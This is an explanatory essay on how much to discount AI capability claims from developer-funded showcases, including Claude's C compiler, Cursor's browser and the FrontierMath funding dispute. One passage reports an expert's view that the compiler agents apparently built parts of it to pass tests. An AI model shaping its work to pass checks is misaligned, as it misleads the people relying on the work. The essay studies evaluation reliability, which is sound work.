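# Discounting Capability Evidence from Developer-Subsidized AI Showcase Projects

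## What a developer-subsidized showcase is

A developer-subsidized showcase is a publicized project that an AI system's developer (its maker or seller) runs or supports to show what the system can do. The support may be money, free use of the developer's models, early access to unreleased ones, or its engineers' time. Showcases appear as blog posts, customer stories and research papers. Forecasters, regulators and buyers treat them as evidence of how capable AI has become. The people who run or report them usually have something to gain if they go well.

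One-off projects of this kind matter more as standard tests become less informative. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks, mostly with automatic grading) can both overstate and understate what AI does in practice, and that long, messy, real projects reveal things benchmarks miss. They concede that such projects are easy to dismiss as unscientific. The projects typically involve one attempt and no standard procedure, and often the only account comes from the people who ran them. AI developers ran several of the projects surveyed in the paper.

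### The forms it takes

In the simplest form, the developer's own staff do the work. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, described moving Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once, rewriting about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, and the result passed all of Bun's existing tests. Sumner put the usage at about $165,000 at list price and guessed that three engineers would have needed a year. He disclosed at the start that he worked for Anthropic and that the model was unreleased. Willison (2026), who blogs about AI tools, pointed out the subsidy, which is that people at Anthropic do not pay for their usage.

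In other showcases, a customer does the work and publishes the account. In *We migrated off Enzyme in 2 weeks* (2026), the software company Asana described how it used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools), to replace an aging tool for testing its code. Asana disclosed an ongoing partnership with OpenAI in the last line of the post. OpenAI's own account, *Asana cleared 5 years of engineering work in 2 weeks with Codex* (2026), does not mention the partnership. Neither company said who paid for the roughly $11,000 of model usage.

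Developers supply people as well as usage. In May OpenAI (2026) announced a majority-owned company, with more than $4 billion of initial investment, whose engineers design, build and test AI systems inside customers' organizations. On a smaller scale, OpenAI offers maintainers of open-source software usage credits and temporary ChatGPT Pro subscriptions, at its sole discretion. Developers also give early access. OpenAI let Cisco, Temporal, Superhuman and Kodiak try Codex before its public release, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Debuts Codex AI Agent for Developers*. A researcher who gets a model before release is in much the same position as those firms, because the access is valuable and the developer can decline to offer it again.

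A showcase can also be an academic study that a developer pays for or helps to write. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) examined AI Consult, a tool built on an OpenAI model that warns clinicians in Nairobi of possible mistakes. Seven of the eighteen authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda Health, the clinic network that built and used the tool.

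### What counts as a tie

A tie is any link that gives the people running or reporting a showcase a stake in its success, such as pay, free usage, early access or equity. Advertising law has long defined such ties broadly. In its guidance on endorsements, the US Federal Trade Commission (2025) requires advertisers and endorsers to disclose connections that might affect how much weight an audience gives an endorsement, if the audience would not expect them. Free or discounted products count even if the seller asks for nothing in return, and so does early access. The Commission accepts that some connections are too slight to matter.

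Some researchers now face a similar question about AI. In the checklist attached to *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), researchers are asked to disclose any free access to computing power or models, whether or not they believe it affected the work. The reply lists about $70 of model usage, which a Swiss public grant covered. Few readers would discount a paper over $70, but they can only judge that a tie is trivial if they know how large it is.

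### Why developers run them anyway

Publicity is one motive for subsidizing a showcase, but there are also respectable ones. Hardly anyone outside Anthropic could have tried the Bun rewrite when Sumner did, because the model was not yet on sale, and few could have afforded it. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of another Anthropic project, in which agents wrote a C compiler (a program that turns code into machine instructions), at around $20,000 for a single attempt.

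Skill is scarce too. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely, who writes the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, concluded that to repeat the Bun result, a team would need a motivated engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely robust set of tests, and would have to spend heavily without knowing how well it would work. The rewrite was real work as well as a demonstration, since Bun had a long list of memory bugs that its maintainers wanted gone.

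Without showcases, there would be less evidence of what agents can do, and it would arrive later. What an agent manages today under favorable conditions may soon be common, and Kapoor and colleagues value such projects mainly as early warning. Outsiders can run some showcases themselves, as they did when an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's store for about $1,000. But they also want developers to give outside evaluators access to models before release, which would create a tie between the evaluators and the developers.

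### An invented example, and four places where it can mislead

In an invented example, an AI developer gives a firm $500,000 of free model usage and the help of two of its engineers. The firm then reports that AI agents moved its billing software to a new programming language in two weeks and saved 40% of the planned labor.

Even if every word of the report is true, it can still mislead readers because of the choice of project, unusual help given to the project, the choice of measure, or the choice of what to publish.

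The firm may have chosen its billing software for the project because work on that system was the most likely to go well. Something like this happened at Asana. Dan Ubilla, who leads developer productivity there, told Gergely in *We need to talk about migrations with AI* that the team wanted to prove that language models speed up migrations, and that it chose a low-priority one that would otherwise have sat around for years. Asana said the task suited an agent because it had a clear end point and automatic checks that caught mistakes at once. OpenAI's new deployment company plans to begin a typical engagement by looking for the places where AI can create the most value. That is sensible for the customer, but the resulting success stories will describe the tasks best suited to AI, and a reader who takes them for average tasks will expect too much.

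The billing project had obvious help: half a million dollars of usage and two people with inside knowledge of the model. The next firm to try will probably have neither. Help can also come as sustained encouragement to use the tool. At Penda, clinicians used an early version in only about 60% of visits, and Korom and colleagues found that the later version's effect grew after managers began actively encouraging its use. With coding agents, it is often hard to tell how much the agent did alone, since someone has to step in when it gets stuck. Kapoor and colleagues warn that the headline can overstate the agent's share of the work unless the team records each intervention.

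The measure deserves the most suspicion when it compares the project with something that never happened, as "40% of the planned labor" does. Asana's project shows how uncertain such a baseline can be. OpenAI compared the project's $12,000 cost with roughly $6 million, which it described as the estimate for the previous staffing plan. Asana described the same $6 million as a back-of-the-napkin value for doing the full scope by hand, including better test coverage and cleanup beyond the original migration. Ubilla told Gergely that the figure came from multiplying a generous time per file by more than 3,000 files and an engineer's hourly rate, then adding an allowance for removing the old tool. The "five years" was how long the work would have taken to finish as a low-priority job, not five years of continuous work by a team. Gergely thinks the $6 million is probably too high but finds the two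 weeks credible, since Airbnb had moved 3,500 similar test files in six weeks with the weaker models of early 2025.

The billing report has another gap, because saving labor does not necessarily save money. At $300,000 a year per engineer, the rate Gergely says OpenAI used in its calculation for Asana, 40% of the labor is worth $500,000 only if the original plan required more than four engineer-years. If the plan was smaller and the agents used the whole $500,000 gift, a firm paying for the agents itself would have lost money despite saving 40% of the labor.

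The firm and the developer also choose what to publish. The firm may have tried agents on three other systems and not reported the results, or the developer may have given credits to twenty firms and publicized the one that did best. A developer can also select results within a single announcement. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, the AI safety researcher Chan noted in 2024 that OpenAI had launched its GPT-4o model with results on only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had reported for a rival model. He wondered whether GPT-4o did worse on the other four, which readers could not tell from the announcement alone.

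### A discount is neither a dismissal nor an accusation

A discount is how much less a piece of evidence should change a belief than the same evidence from a disinterested party would. Applying one does not imply that anyone was dishonest. Chan considers outright fraud rare and notes that exaggeration can be unintentional, because it is hard to know how well a model performs. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) also acknowledges that companies and researchers may overstate what a model can do without intending to. The Federal Trade Commission gives the example of a drug company that funds research designed and conducted by an outside organization. Nothing in the example suggests misconduct, but the Commission still wants any advertisement that cites the results to disclose the funding.

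Discounting evidence should not mean dismissing it, and the study of the Nairobi tool shows why. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 patient visits and reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. A suspicious reader who stopped at the list of authors would have missed that these figures came from independent physicians who rated the records, and that the team led with them even though ratings by AI models gave larger reductions of 19% and 22%. The team also reported no significant difference in patients' own accounts of their recovery.

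A later randomized trial of the tool had no OpenAI authors, though three authors came from Penda. The Gates Foundation funded it, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Expert reviewers more often judged the diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate when clinicians had the tool. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant after adjustment.

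Clinicians' decisions did improve in the first study, so dismissing it would have been a mistake, but its findings did not show that patients became healthier.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the idea of a discount exact. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then a single multiplication:

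posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of a hypothesis against its rival before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true.

The billing report is evidence for the hypothesis that a similar firm paying its own costs would get a similar result. This is a stronger claim than that the result happened once, or that it usually happens under the same conditions. Suppose the hypothesis has a prior probability of 20%. Suppose first that the firm had no ties to the developer, and that a report like this would appear with a probability of 60% if the hypothesis is true and 10% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 6, which raises the odds from 1:4 to 6:4, a probability of 60%.

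With the ties included, a good report becomes somewhat more likely if the hypothesis is true, say 80%, and much more likely if it is false, say 40%, because a well-chosen project with free usage and borrowed engineers can succeed where an ordinary firm would fail. The likelihood ratio falls to 2, which makes the odds 2 to 4 and the probability 33%. The discount is the factor of three by which the ties reduce the ratio. Dismissing the report would mean using a ratio of 1, which would leave the probability at 20%.

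These inputs are made up, and research on sponsored trials in medicine and education is a better guide to their size. But the arithmetic does show that the discount depends on the hypothesis as well as the source. If the hypothesis were only that agents can move billing software to a new language when they have every advantage, it would already assume the free usage and the two engineers. A favorable report would then be improbable under the rival hypothesis unless someone had made a serious error or lied, so the same report, from the same firm with the same ties, would deserve a much smaller discount.

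## Stating what the demonstration is evidence for

The discount depends on the hypothesis, so a forecaster has to write the hypothesis down before deciding how much to discount. This is seldom easy to do from an announcement. For example, "AI agents moved our billing software in two weeks" can mean at least three different things, and the same report supports them to very different degrees.

- An existence claim: the system did this at least once, under the stated conditions. Agents moved this firm's billing software to a new language in two weeks, with $500,000 of free usage and two of the developer's engineers to help.
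- A rate claim: the system succeeds at this kind of task in a given share of attempts. With the same help, agents finish seven out of ten such moves.
- A field claim: ordinary users will get this result at ordinary cost and with ordinary help. A firm that pays for its own usage and has only its own engineers can expect the same two weeks.

Rewriting an announcement in these forms mostly shows what it leaves out. A rate needs a count of attempts, a description of the kind of task and a rule for what counts as success. A field claim also needs a price and some account of the people involved. An announcement with none of this can establish only the existence claim. It may still be weak evidence for the others (the invented billing report raised the probability of a field claim from 20% to 33%), but a reader who takes it as a field claim is relying mostly on their own assumptions.

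### What a single success establishes

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that when an AI system completes a task, this conclusively shows that it has the capability. The success sets a lower bound on what the system can do. If someone holds that no AI system can write a working C compiler, a single compiler written by one is a counterexample, however many other attempts failed and whoever paid for the one that worked. So a claim that a system did something once can survive ties to the developer that would badly damage a claim about how often it succeeds, although the reader still has to believe that the success happened as described.

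The bound applies to the whole arrangement, however, and not to the model alone. The full claim is that this model produced this result in this harness (the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and repeated attempts), with this much computing, these human helpers and these tests. Without the tests, the claim would describe an experiment that nobody has run. Barnett and Thiergart make a related point about ordinary evaluations. A system that answers 60% of the questions in a standard set will probably do about as well on further questions from that set, but the tasks in real work are not drawn from a standard set.

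The defects in a showcase also don't mark the upper limit of what the model could have done, because they depend on the conditions of the showcase. Barnett and Thiergart cite a security test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a certain class of software flaws. In a better harness, the same model exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

A single success is very little evidence of how often a system succeeds. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%, since those rates would produce that result less than 5% of the time. Even this assumes that the published attempt was the only one, and unpublished attempts would weaken the evidence. Kapoor and colleagues therefore treat a one-off success as evidence that something is feasible, and recommend that evaluators also report, where practical,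 how often the system succeeds for a given budget.

They also complain that two well-known showcases of early 2026 left it unclear what was being measured. These were Anthropic's C compiler and a web browser from Cursor, which sells AI coding tools. Outsiders could inspect and run the code in both cases, so they can work out fairly precisely which claims the evidence supports.

### Claude's C compiler

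In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how he set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler from scratch in Rust. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced about 100,000 lines of code. The model took in 2 billion tokens (word fragments) and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three processor families. It could also compile several large programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the game Doom, and it passed 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

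Carlini said he wanted to find out what language models can "just barely achieve", in order to prepare for what they will later do reliably. That amounts to testing an existence claim. He also reported that, on the same project, the first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any real large project.

No one steered the agents from moment to moment, but a great deal of human work supported them. Carlini wrote that most of his effort went into the agents' environment, including the tests. He looked for good test suites, watched for the agents' mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he built automatic checks to prevent this.

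Carlini's most important intervention involved GCC, the standard free C compiler, which people have been improving since 1987. The agents had easily divided up the test suites by each taking a different failing test. But the kernel was one huge task, and all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug and overwrote one another's repairs. Carlini then wrote a harness that compiled a random selection of most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files compiled with the new compiler. If it failed, the harness could switch more files back to GCC to narrow down which ones were responsible. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

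This condition limits the bound a good deal. The agents were stuck until Carlini made use of a program that already did their task correctly. Someone who wants a compiler for a new language, or most other kinds of new software, has no such reference to compare against.

Carlini openly described the remaining defects. The compiler could not generate compact enough code for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, so it used GCC for that stage. The demonstration video also relied on GCC's assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into machine code and join the pieces into one program. The code the new compiler produced was less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off, and it could not compile every project. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems without fully succeeding. A reader who saw only the code's description page,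 Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, would have gotten a stronger impression, because it lists an assembler and a linker among the parts the agents wrote from scratch.

Outside engineers began testing within days. For *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an independent tester compiled all 2,844 of the kernel's C files without error, but linking them failed with more than 40,000 errors. This does not necessarily contradict Carlini. The tester used GCC for the boot stage and for files already in assembly language, but apparently not to assemble the rest, so the fault may lie in a part that Carlini had already called buggy.

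The same tester reported that the database program SQLite gave correct answers when built with the new compiler but ran 737 times slower than with unoptimized GCC. A single query took 7,432 seconds of the total, which was about two hours and six minutes. Without that query, the slowdown would have been roughly tenfold, so "ten times slower, with at least one disastrous exception" is a fairer description. The tester blamed inefficient use of the processor's registers and cache, but by the article's own figures that accounts for a factor of only about ten, so something else probably went wrong in the slow query.

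Another independent test, *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC*, found that Claude's compiler handled a wide range of C features correctly. But it accepted four of six deliberately broken programs without a warning, while GCC flagged all six.

The 99% is the number most likely to mislead. It measures how often the finished compiler passed a test, but readers could mistake it for how often agents that set out to build a compiler end up with a good one. Carlini's evidence for that second rate is one attempt with this model.

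Even as a description of the compiler, the 99% depends on the choice of tests. Regehr's research group makes tools that test compilers with randomly generated programs, and the new compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from another (Regehr, 2026). Lattner (2026), who built the Clang compiler, had already expected this sort of trouble. In *The Claude C Compiler*, he called the project a real milestone and compared it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. But he saw signs that the agents had designed parts of it to pass the tests, and he doubted that it would do well on much else.

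Regehr's next step partly resolves that doubt. He reduced each failure to a few lines and had Codex repair the bugs one by one. After 11 repairs, about 200,000 new random programs from each tool revealed no further mistranslation. He pointed out that this result was not guaranteed, since the compiler could have been so specialized to its original tests that no small set of repairs would be enough. Still, he called these basic bugs that no serious compiler would contain, and said the compiler is not even a useful prototype for people who work on production compilers. He also thought that a great many programmers could not have written anything as capable in six months. These judgments are compatible because the first compares the compiler with GCC and the second compares it with what most programmers can do.

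Public reactions both overstated and understated the result. Some admirers said that Claude had done in two weeks what took people 37 years. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a reply from Steve Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who pointed out that GCC fully worked for the C of 1987 and that the following decades were spent keeping up with new languages and machines. Some critics said that the agents had merely reproduced code from their training data. Lattner agrees that the data included GCC and its rival LLVM, and that Claude effectively translated large parts of them, but he finds the complaint ridiculous because he learned from GCC himself. For a forecaster, the training data doesn't undermine the existence claim, but it means that any rate could apply only to software of which many good examples already exist.

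### Cursor's FastRender browser

In January 2026 Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, announced on X that a swarm of AI agents had run for a week without interruption and built a web browser that "kind of works". *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the post drew more than 6 million views. The post also described the browser's rendering engine, the part that turns a page's code into a picture, as "from-scratch", with its own software for running JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive. The forum commenter nindalf quoted those words to attack them.

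The engineer's own account was more restrained. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin wrote that hundreds of agents had worked for close to a week and produced over a million lines of code. He called it building a browser "from scratch" and showed the browser on screen, but he did not say that it was finished or that readers could run it. His subject was how to coordinate agents. In his first design, 20 agents achieved about as much as two or three would have, because they kept waiting for one another. In the version that worked, some agents planned, others carried out the tasks, and another judged at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Lin found that GPT-5.2 suited such long work best.

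There was an immediate dispute over whether the code compiled. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, embedding-shapes (2026) tried to build it and got 34 errors, then checked the last 100 saved versions and found none that compiled cleanly. Wilson Lin replied on Hacker News that the agents sometimes left the code incomplete, that it had worked when he published, and that he had now added a newer version that fixed the problem.

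Lin's later explanation makes this more plausible than it sounds. He said in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) that the harness deliberately tolerated small errors, because requiring every version to compile would have slowed the agents down. The project had nearly 30,000 saved versions by then, so a search of 100 covers very little of its history. But the critic's main complaint, that Cursor published a claim about a program without identifying any version a reader could build, still stands. Nobody outside the company has shown that the code worked on the day of the announcement.

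The evidence improved within days. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, which shares its title with Lin's post, Willison (2026) reports that he followed the newly added instructions and got a working browser window. Google's home page looked mostly right, though its buttons had lost their styling and a huge plus sign floated beside one of them. His own blog was legible but repeated a closing quotation mark several times. He had recently predicted that a mostly AI-built browser would arrive by 2029, and he was impressed, but he did not expect such projects to compete with Chrome or Firefox any time soon. When Lin demonstrated the browser to him a few days later, Wikipedia and CNN were usable but a little slow, and JavaScript was off because an agent had disabled the unfinished engine.

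"From scratch" was an exaggeration, though a smaller one than the critics made out. Lin confirmed to Willison that the agents used existing libraries for graphics and text shaping, which he considers reasonable because other major browsers do too. They also used a library called Taffy for two common kinds of page layout, which he thought they should perhaps have written themselves, and a ready-made JavaScript engine as a stopgap. Another commenter in the Hacker News discussion found that the project used parts of Servo, an existing browser engine, to parse HTML and match style rules. By Lin's account, the agents were writing the rest of the layout, the painting of the page and much else, so nindalf was wrong to conclude that the project was "just servo" with extra steps. The glitches support Lin's account. Willison took them as a sign that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing engine,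 which would have drawn the pages properly.

Headlines were also inaccurate. The Decoder announced that the swarm "delivers a working browser", which suggests something a person might use. The headline of Goldman's article described agents building and running a browser for a week "with no human help", but it was the agents that ran for a week, not the browser. Nobody could steer them during a run, according to Lin, but he had spent months on the project and had designed and redesigned the harness and the instructions. The article itself was more measured and quoted a Cursor engineer who would not replace Chrome with FastRender.

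The cost is the weakest part of the record. Kapoor and colleagues list about 3 billion tokens and $10,000 to $50,000, but Lin wrote of "trillions of tokens", which is hundreds of times more. A screen he showed Willison favors the larger figure, since a single cluster of agents, working on one aspect of the browser, had taken in 12.9 billion tokens in about 46 hours. Because the cost is so uncertain, nobody can say what an ordinary user would pay. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) credits a later and far smaller browser to one engineer with one agent, which suggests that a swarm may not be necessary.

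### The claims side by side

In the table, "unsupported" means the showcase alone does not establish the claim, which may still be true. The entries cover Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and newer models may well do better.

| Project | Claim | Status | What would change the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's C compiler | Existence: 16 agents, with Carlini's tests and GCC as a reference, wrote a compiler that can translate large real programs | Supported | Evidence that people wrote substantial parts of the code |
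| Claude's C compiler | Rate: agents succeed at projects of this kind in a known share of attempts | Unsupported | Repeated runs on several comparable projects, chosen in advance, with every failure counted |
| Claude's C compiler | Field: an ordinary team can get dependable software of this size for about $20,000 | Unsupported | Results from outside teams that pay list price, record their own hours and put the software into daily use |
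| FastRender | Existence: a swarm of agents, using some existing libraries, wrote a browser that shows pages legibly but with errors | Supported for the version Willison ran | Logs showing that people did much of the repair work would weaken it; a version from the day of the announcement that compiles would extend it |
| FastRender | Rate: week-long swarms usually end with working software | Unsupported | The number of long runs Cursor started, and the share that ended in a program that compiled and passed tests fixed beforehand |
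| FastRender | Field: a customer can get a usable browser, or something as complex, by the same method | Unsupported | The full bill, and outside teams that get usable products from the same harness |

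## Finding out who paid, who ran it and who chose to publish

Even an existence claim depends on somebody's account of what happened, so a forecaster needs to know whose account it is. It is better to ask six separate questions than just whether the project was sponsored, because a developer can pay for a project without influencing the result, or control everything that matters without paying.

- Who paid, whether in money, free usage or engineers' time?
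- Who did the work? This includes the people who built the harness, wrote the tests or stepped in when the agents got stuck.
- Who chose the task, and did they choose it before or after seeing how well the system did?
- Who scored the result? Tests that existed before the agents started, like Bun's, are more reassuring than the team's own estimate of the labor it saved.
- Who could have stopped publication? Confidentiality agreements and a right to approve drafts both matter, and announcements seldom mention either.
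- Who stands to gain later, for example through equity, repeat business, a job or early access to the next model?

The answers tend to be in places few people read, such as acknowledgments, authors' biographies and the last line of a blog post. Comparing a paper's versions can also help, since authors sometimes add a disclosure late. If nobody involved will answer a question, the right entry is "unknown" rather than "no one".

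### A working definition of a tie

Researchers who study drug trials have already had to define sponsorship. In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) compared trials of the same psychiatric drugs with and without the manufacturer's involvement. The paper counted a drug as sponsored if its maker or marketer funded the trial, an author was affiliated with the company, the data came from documents on the company's website, or the authors named the company in their acknowledgments or conflict-of-interest statement.

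This adapts easily to AI. A showcase has a tie to the developer if any of the following is true:

1. The developer paid for any part of it, in money or in kind.
2. Anyone who ran or reported it worked for the developer.
3. The result rests on data that the developer holds and outsiders cannot check.
4. Anyone involved declares an interest in the developer or thanks it for support.

The third condition is broader than Oostrom's because an AI developer may hold the logs of a run or the answers to a test without posting them online.

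Free usage and early access meet the first condition, and loaned engineers meet the first two. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes resources that a provider can withdraw at its own discretion from those it can't. On that basis, it treats evaluators as controlling what a philanthropic grant pays for, but as only partly controlling what they do with a provider's credits. By the same reasoning, $10,000 of credits that a developer can cancel is a stronger tie than $10,000 paid in advance.

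Oostrom's rule would catch equity only if the holder declared it. Equity can also be a stronger tie than a fee, since a fixed fee stays the same whatever the result, while a shareholder gains if the showcase raises the developer's value. A forecaster should therefore ask about equity directly.

Later employment is the hardest case, because someone who joins a developer a year after praising its model may have had no tie at the time. Discounting the work of everyone who later took such a job would also rule out much of the field. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with developers' staff. A reasonable rule is to count a later job as a tie if hiring talks began before publication, and otherwise to note the job without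 discounting the work.

Oostrom also attaches sponsorship to individual drugs rather than whole trials. If an employee of the firm that markets one antidepressant helps write up a trial comparing it with a rival's, only the first drug counts as sponsored. The same distinction applies to AI comparisons, because a developer that publishes a table of scores has a stake in its own model looking better than its rivals'.

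OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 is a recent example. Fortune (2026) compared snapshots of the announcement and found that one score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours, then stood at 83% the next day. The figure for an older OpenAI model also dipped and recovered, so this doesn't look like an attempt to make a competitor look worse. A spokesperson said that OpenAI always verifies its results before publication and that adjustments to a draft are normal. Still, OpenAI alone decided which number to show, and a reader who looked at the wrong time would have seen a rival's score almost ten points lower than it had been earlier that day.

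### The FrontierMath case

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, built it with more than 60 mathematicians. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced it in *FrontierMath* that November. None of the six leading models they tested could solve more than 2% of the problems. On December 20 OpenAI demonstrated a new model, o3, which scored just over 25%, according to Fortune (2025).

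On the same day, Epoch posted the fifth version of its paper, which thanked OpenAI for its support. The first four versions had not mentioned OpenAI. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed this out and said many of the mathematicians had not known about the connection. Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding, or OpenAI's access to the data, until around the time of the o3 launch. He called this a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder.

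Epoch AI then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch said that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for 50 still in preparation, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore study a test that its competitors could not. Epoch had asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November announcement, but received it only ahead of the o3 launch.

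OpenAI ran and scored the December test itself. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that he personally believed the result but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had done its own evaluation. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but Besiroglu described this as a verbal agreement. Several people who replied to him made a good case that this was not enough. A developer that can run a test as often as it likes can use the scores to choose between versions of a model, which may raise the final score without any training on the problems. Access to the answers is therefore a tie even if the developer keeps its promise not to train on them.

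In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, and it scored about 10%, according to a TechCrunch report republished by BusinessGhana. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* still lists the three possible reasons Epoch gave for the gap. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or given the model more computing time, or the difference may have come from the problems, since OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 and Epoch used 290.

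The choice of problems is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the scores. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the larger set contains nearly all of the smaller one, those answers would give a score of roughly 15% on 290 problems, even if the model solved none of the new ones.

A fourth reason is that the two tests used different models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the unreleased o3 on its own reasoning puzzles, said the public version was a different model tuned for chat and products, and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI also said the company had optimized the released model for speed and practical use. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reported that the public version did significantly worse than the preview on ARC Prize's tests. This is the most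 persuasive evidence, because it shows the same kind of drop on a test that OpenAI did not own.

OpenAI probably did have a system that solved a quarter of the problems, so the existence claim holds. But reading the 25% as a field claim would overstate the performance customers would get by a factor of about two and a half.

Epoch has since been much more open. It promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they begin work, and to disclose both publicly. A year later, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that OpenAI could see all 290 private problems in the main set and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, a harder set of 48, OpenAI could see 28 problems with their solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20.

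These hidden problems make it possible to check whether OpenAI's access inflates its scores. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI could see and 10 of the 20 it could not see, the opposite of what cheating would produce. GPT-5.4 Pro did somewhat better on the main-set problems whose solutions OpenAI held than on the others (52% against 42%) and worse on the visible part of Tier 4 than on the hidden part (25% against 55%), but neither difference was statistically significant. These results are far better evidence than a verbal promise, but a modest advantage could easily go undetected with so few problems, and none of the results test o3 itself.

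Errors in the benchmark were a more serious problem than its tie to OpenAI. In 2024 Epoch estimated that about 1 in 20 problems contained errors. In June 2026 it released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Every earlier score therefore came from a flawed test, whoever ran it, and a forecaster who looked only at OpenAI's funding would have missed this. The test can also measure little further progress, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4.

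### Why control matters more than money

In July 2025 xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, paid Epoch to test Grok 4 on FrontierMath and gave Epoch computing credits. This support counts as a tie under the working definition. But Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement, kept full editorial control and had a policy of publishing every result. It published Grok 4's score of 2% on Tier 4. That score may slightly understate Grok 4's performance, because 8 of the 48 problems ran into technical errors and Epoch's rules generally marked such answers wrong.

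| Question | o3, December 2024 | Grok 4, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | OpenAI, for the problems and its own test | xAI, for the test |
| Who did the work? | OpenAI | Epoch |
| Who chose the task? | OpenAI commissioned the problems and chose to feature the score | Epoch had already built the test; xAI recommended one setting |
| Who scored the result? | OpenAI | Epoch |
| Who could stop publication? | OpenAI, for its own score | Epoch alone |
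| Who stands to gain later? | OpenAI from publicity, Epoch from further commissions | xAI from a good score, Epoch from further paid tests |

The two results deserve very different discounts even though both developers paid, so the discount can't depend on money alone. A fee that doesn't depend on the result does little to change the probability of a favorable report. Control over scoring changes it directly, because whoever has that control decides how to treat doubtful answers, failed runs and unusual settings. Control over publication lets a developer hold back bad results. In drug trials, Oostrom attributes most of the advantage of sponsored drugs to this kind of selective publication, and finds little sign that sponsors designed their trials differently.

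The FrontierMath contract supports the same conclusion. Its worst term kept OpenAI's role secret, but it also gave Epoch the right to test any model and publish the result. That right was the contract's best term, because without it the public might never have seen the 10% score.

Money still matters when the relationship is likely to continue, because no contract can remove an evaluator's wish to be hired again. OpenAI, for example, later commissioned harder problems from Epoch. Adan and colleagues draw on earlier work about researchers who rely on companies' infrastructure and feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even if nobody tells them what to write. A record of publishing embarrassing results about paying clients, as Epoch did with Grok 4, is some reassurance.

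### How independent outside evaluators are in 2026

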